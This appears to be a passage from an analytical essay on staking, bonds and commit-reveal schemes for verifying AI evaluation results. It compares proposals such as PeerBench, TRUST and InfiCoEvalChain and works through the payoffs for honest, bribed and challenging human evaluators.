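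Pardasani and Singh compared 36 pairings of a judge and a model across subjective and factual questions. Three pairings showed a difference that was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two, so this is weak evidence of bias. They ran the commit-reveal software on a simulated ledger for developers, and nobody deposited any money. They also note that a judge might recognise a model by its writing style.

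Evaluators can fix the rules of a test in advance in the same way. A draft from the US standards agency NIST compares this practice to preregistration in science, according to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, the Manifund funding page for a project that builds tools for it. The project had just begun talking to its first possible pilot partner.

### PeerBench's sealed tests

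*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a platform where outside contributors write secret tests for AI models. A contributor submits a test with a scoring program, and a server records a fingerprint of both and has the registered models answer the questions. Reviewers see small random parts of the test as images, check them against the fingerprint and re-run the scoring. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. Tests with higher ratings, or from contributors with better reputations, count for more in the ranking of models. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the whole test.

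Showing reviewers a random part of the test takes little work and can be very effective. Suppose a contributor marks 40 of a model's 400 answers wrong when they were right, lowering its score by 10 points. If a public lottery picks 40 of the 400 answers for reviewers to check, there is about a 99% chance that they will include at least one of the altered marks. This helps only if reviewers can tell from an answer whether its mark is correct.

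The reviewers' incentives are less convincing. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely her ratings correlate with the final consensus, and she can see the ratings others have already given the same test. She can build a good reputation by copying them, much as Bittensor's validators could copy scores. Commit-reveal would make copying harder.

PeerBench would also take deposits from contributors and reviewers, and slash those deposits for malicious tests or "systematic deviation from consensus". A prototype is online, but it may not collect deposits. Wohnig and colleagues include deposits in the registration step in one place but describe them as part of "an ideal workflow" in another.

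### What TRUST would pay its auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking the written reasoning of AI models. The system splits the reasoning into small segments and has computer programs, language models or human experts vote on whether each segment is sound. A human auditor earns a reward if her vote agrees with the consensus. If it doesn't, she may lose part of her stake, which becomes more likely as her reputation falls.

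In their example, the reward is 6 units, the penalty is 8, and an auditor with the worst reputation loses the penalty half the time when she disagrees. Honest human auditors are wrong 30% of the time. If the consensus is always right, an honest auditor with the worst reputation earns an average of

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units

per segment. A malicious auditor who always votes for the wrong answer loses an average of 4.

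An auditor who approves everything without reading it could do better than either. If 90% of segments are sound, this auditor earns 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 = 5 units. To counter this, TRUST plants segments whose correct verdict is already known. With these payoffs, careful work would pay better than approving everything only if faulty planted segments made up more than 22% of the total. A heavier penalty for missing a planted error would reduce that share.

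*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the system and calculates that a panel of five human auditors would correctly pass a segment 84.7% of the time, assuming that one auditor in ten is malicious and that four correct votes are needed. But under these assumptions each auditor is right only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), so the formula gives about 39%. The paper also acknowledges that its example payoffs fail one of its own conditions for making malicious auditors lose money, and it raises the minimum probability of slashing from 20% to 35% to fix this.

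The 2026 paper also describes a leaderboard that comes close to a staked bounty:

1. A sponsor publishes the fingerprint of a secret test and deposits money that it loses if the test is poor.
2. A developer registers the fingerprint of a model and also makes a deposit. It can't change the model afterwards, and withdrawing it invalidates the score.
3. Several independent computers run the model on each question.
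4. Auditors grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a blockchain permanently records the scores.

The sponsor's deposit is a useful addition because an evaluator can run a bad test honestly. But the leaderboard wouldn't work for closed models unless their developers handed over copies. Huang and colleagues report experiments on checking reasoning and supervising AI agents, but none on this leaderboard.

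### Other partial designs

*InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires evaluators to deposit tokens and submit scores by commit-reveal, then pays them according to how close their scores are to the median. Yang, Li and colleagues say that their platform works and that they will release it soon. They also measured how much scores vary when someone repeats a test with slightly different settings, and found a standard deviation of 1.67 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 2.71 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A bond on either benchmark would have to tolerate differences of that size.

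*MAGNET* (2026) proposes a network for training specialised AI models, in which a panel decides disputes and each member deposits a bond. Its method for agreeing on evaluations exists in software but has not yet passed validation on the live network. Ritual Foundation's *Request for Startups* invites someone to build prize pools that pay automatically when a model reaches a verified score. The *evals bounty* (2024) from the British government's AI Security Institute promised £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful new test, so it rewarded people for writing evaluations rather than for checking them.

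| Proposal | Who deposits money | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| PeerBench (Wohnig and colleagues) | test contributors and reviewers | prototype online, deposits uncertain |
| TRUST leaderboard (Huang and colleagues) | test sponsors, developers and auditors | described on paper |
| InfiCoEvalChain (Yang and colleagues) | evaluators | built, according to its developers |
| Commit-reveal for AI judges (Pardasani and Singh) | nobody | small pilot on a simulated ledger |
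| *MAGNET* | members of the dispute panel | partly built |

### A worked example

The following design is an illustration, and its dollar amounts are assumptions. An evaluator claims that a model scores 20% on a sealed test of 400 hacking problems, with a standard error of 2 points. A low score is reassuring, so the model's developer would like the evaluator to understate the score.

1. **The test.** Before the developer registers the model, the test's author publishes a fingerprint of the questions and the marking program. Doing this first keeps the author from choosing questions to suit the model. The rules fix the harness, the prompts and the computing budget.
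2. **Access.** The developer publishes the model's fingerprint and gives a copy to an independent host, which runs it for all testers. The developer also deposits $250,000 and forfeits it if it withdraws access during the next six months.
3. **The evaluator.** A central fund picks an evaluator at random and pays her $30,000 for a test that costs $20,000 to run. She deposits a bond of $250,000 from her own money for four weeks.
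4. **Publication.** She publishes the score and a fingerprint of her complete logs. A public lottery then picks 40 questions, and she publishes the logs for those.
5. **Challenges.** For two weeks, anyone can file a sealed challenge with a bond of $25,000.
6. **Re-runs.** When this period ends, the fund opens the challenges. Every challenged result gets a re-run. A lottery also selects half of the unchallenged results, and the fund pays for those re-runs.
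7. **The tolerance.** A second tester, again picked at random, repeats all 400 questions. If the new score is within 6 points of the original, the original stands. Otherwise a third tester repeats the test, and the evaluator loses her bond only if both re-runs miss her score by more than 6 points in the same direction.
8. **The panel.** Three named experts check that the testers used the right model and followed the rules. They receive a fixed fee and may not own shares in the developer or its competitors or bet on the result.
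9. **Appeal.** Either side has a week to appeal to a second panel, which can order another re-run. Nobody receives any money until the appeal is over.

Finding panel members could be difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies that build it. The paper would allow exceptions to its independence rules, but only if auditors justify and prominently disclose them.

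The money moves as follows:

| What happens | Evaluator | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody re-runs the test | keeps the fee and recovers the bond | no challenger |
| A random re-run confirms the score | keeps the fee and recovers the bond | no challenger |
| A re-run after a challenge confirms the score | keeps the fee, recovers the bond and receives $5,000 | loses $25,000, of which $20,000 pays for the re-run |
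| Two re-runs contradict the score | loses the fee and the bond | recovers the bond and receives $75,000 |

If several people challenge the same false score, they share the $75,000. The rest of the evaluator's bond goes to the fund, so the panel has no financial reason to slash her.

### Three participants' payoffs

An honest evaluator earns $10,000 after the cost of the test. Locking up the bond costs her about $960 at an interest rate of 5% a year. She could also lose the bond because of chance differences in a re-run, but this would happen only about 0.5% of the time. *OVIG* (2026), a bonded scheme for checking AI training, assumes the same rate of wrongful rejection. If nobody challenges her, this risk costs her about $760 on average, including the lost fee, which leaves a profit of about $8,300.

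Now suppose the model's real score is 30%, and the developer pays an evaluator $75,000 in advance to report 20%. She skips the test and invents logs with plausible wrong answers, which the 40 published examples may not expose. The lottery selects half of all results for re-running, and when hers is selected, both re-runs will contradict her report about 92% of the time. She therefore has a 46% chance of losing the bond. On average she loses about $25,000, even after counting the bribe. The bribe would have to exceed about $108,000 to make lying more profitable than honest work.

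Someone who challenges an honest report at random loses about $24,500 on average. A challenger can expect to profit if they think there is more than a 27% chance that the score is wrong by 10 points. A competitor might still accept the loss to cast doubt on a good report for a few weeks, so the fund should publish the original score alongside the challenge.

The order of steps 5 and 6 prevents an evaluator from using an accomplice to recover part of her bond. If she could wait until the lottery had selected her report, an accomplice could challenge it and win back $75,000. Under this order, the accomplice would have to file before the lottery, which would make a re-run certain. Her expected loss from slashing would rise from $115,000 to about $161,000, even after subtracting the accomplice's reward.

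Random re-runs add about $10,300 to the cost of each report, so the fund would spend roughly $40,000 per evaluation plus the panel's fees. Developers could cover this by paying a fixed rate into the fund, which would work like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment.

### Where the design holds up

The table compares the design with the eight conditions from the discussion of bond sizes. The last column replaces the score with the claim that "this model cannot do X", where X could be breaking into a well-defended company network.

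| Condition | "Scores 20% on this test" | "Cannot do X" |
|---|---|---|
| The bond outweighs the gain from lying | yes, for bribes up to about $108,000 | doubtful, because nobody knows how likely discovery is |
| The evaluator can afford the bond | only if she has $250,000 to risk | harder, because the bond has to be larger |
| Others can repeat the test | yes, through the host | they can repeat it, but that may not be enough to find X |
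| Checking pays when reports are honest | yes, the fund pays for it | the fund can pay for re-runs, but not for an endless search |
| An accomplice can't rescue the bond | yes, because the lottery comes last | only if the reward stays well below the bond |
| The adjudicator can recognise a false claim | usually, by comparing scores | only after someone demonstrates X |
| The rules state a tolerance | yes, 6 points | there is no score to compare |
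| The fee covers the risk to honest evaluators | yes | probably not |

The design has limits even for the score. A score falsified by 5 points would go undetected in about 90% of re-runs, so the bond mainly protects readers against errors of about 10 points or more. Deterring a $1 million bribe would require a bond of about $2.2 million, or $1.1 million if the fund re-ran every test. Bribing the second tester could also work, because a single matching re-run ends the dispute. Picking that tester at random and at the last moment makes such a bribe harder to arrange.

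A bounty on the claim that the model can't do X fails for a more basic reason. A re-run under the same rules will usually produce the same failure, even if a better prompt would have succeeded. Suppose instead that the evaluator loses her bond if anyone later gets the model to do X, and that the chance of this is 10% if she searched carefully and honestly but 30% if she took a bribe to hide a known weakness. The bribe raises her chance of losing the bond by only 20 percentage points, so deterring a $75,000 bribe requires a bond of about $375,000. An honest evaluator would then lose $37,500 on average, more than her entire fee.

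The evaluator could instead post a bond on a narrower statement, for example that her team spent 300 hours following a published procedure and did not get the model to do X. A panel can check this against her logs. The developer, which wants people to believe the broader claim, could fund a separate prize for anyone who proves it wrong. The evaluator would then be responsible for her work and the developer for the model. As with other bounties, an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence unless capable people had tried to win it.

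### Punishing the evaluator who is right

Several of the proposed systems penalise people for disagreeing with the majority. In *PolyLink* (2025), a design for a network that runs AI models on many people's devices, validators lose part of their stake if their score for a model is too far from the median. Such rules can penalise someone who is right when the majority is wrong.

Suppose five evaluators test a model's hacking ability. Four use a standard prompt and report scores of 19%, 20%, 20% and 21%. The fifth finds a better prompt and gets 35%, which is closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve. Under the narrowest setting of Yang and colleagues' payment rule, the two evaluators who reported 20% would each receive about 31 of the 100 tokens, and those who reported 19% and 21% would each receive about 19. The fifth would get almost nothing. Under *PolyLink*'s rule, she would also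 lose part of her stake if the threshold were below 15 points.

TRUST has the same problem. An auditor who votes correctly against a mistaken consensus receives the same payoff as a malicious auditor who votes against a correct one. Her reputation also falls, so the next disagreement is more likely to cost her money.

The case for penalising reviewers who deviate from the median is that most of them are probably careless or dishonest, and a few liars can't easily move a median. PeerBench would punish only systematic deviation, so a reviewer could give an occasional unusual rating without penalty. But it would also punish a reviewer whose method is consistently better, because their ratings would deviate systematically too.

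*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) offers an alternative for disputes about published content. Jurors recover their bonds if they vote on time and write an assessment that gets an average rating of at least "neutral" in an anonymous review. A juror can therefore disagree with the majority and keep her bond if the raters find her reasoning acceptable. However, the raters may still reject a good argument because they share the majority's mistake.

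The illustrative design avoids much of this problem because it compares an evaluator only with re-runs of her own test. The fifth evaluator could register her prompt as a separate protocol and post a bond on the 35%. If re-runs under each protocol gave results similar to the original ones, all five evaluators would keep their bonds. Readers would also learn that the model's score depends heavily on the prompt.

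### Liability, warranties and insurance

Auditors already take on some financial risk, because someone who loses money due to a careless audit can sometimes sue. Damages can far exceed a $250,000 bond, but the person suing usually has to prove that the audit was negligent and caused the loss, which can take years. Contracts may also limit what the auditor owes. A bond pays out faster and doesn't require the challenger to have suffered a loss, but its rules must define a false result precisely enough for a panel to decide within weeks.

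Under a warranty, the developer promises its customer a level of performance and owes a refund or repair if the model falls short. This works well for a claim such as "the model reads invoices with at least 98% accuracy", because the customer can check it on her own invoices and cares more about that result than about a benchmark score. A warranty is less useful to someone who has no contract with the developer, such as a person who might be harmed by a customer's use of the model.

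Performance insurance moves the risk to a third company. Suppose a hospital buys a policy that pays $500,000 if a model misreads more than 5% of its records in a year. If the insurer charges $20,000, it presumably thinks the chance of having to pay is below 4%. The insurer has good reason to test the model carefully before selling the policy, and the hospital can roughly estimate the risk from the premium. But the policy covers only this hospital's records, and the hospital and the insurer still have to agree on how to count the errors.

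For ordinary commercial claims, a warranty or an insurance policy seems more useful than a bond, because the customer's own experience helps settle the dispute. A bond adds most when many people rely on a published score but none has a contract with the evaluator. It could also work with insurance, since an insurer might charge less for a model whose test results had held up in random re-runs. But if an evaluator could insure her own bond, she would have much less reason to be careful, so the rules should forbid it or require her to bear a large part of any loss.
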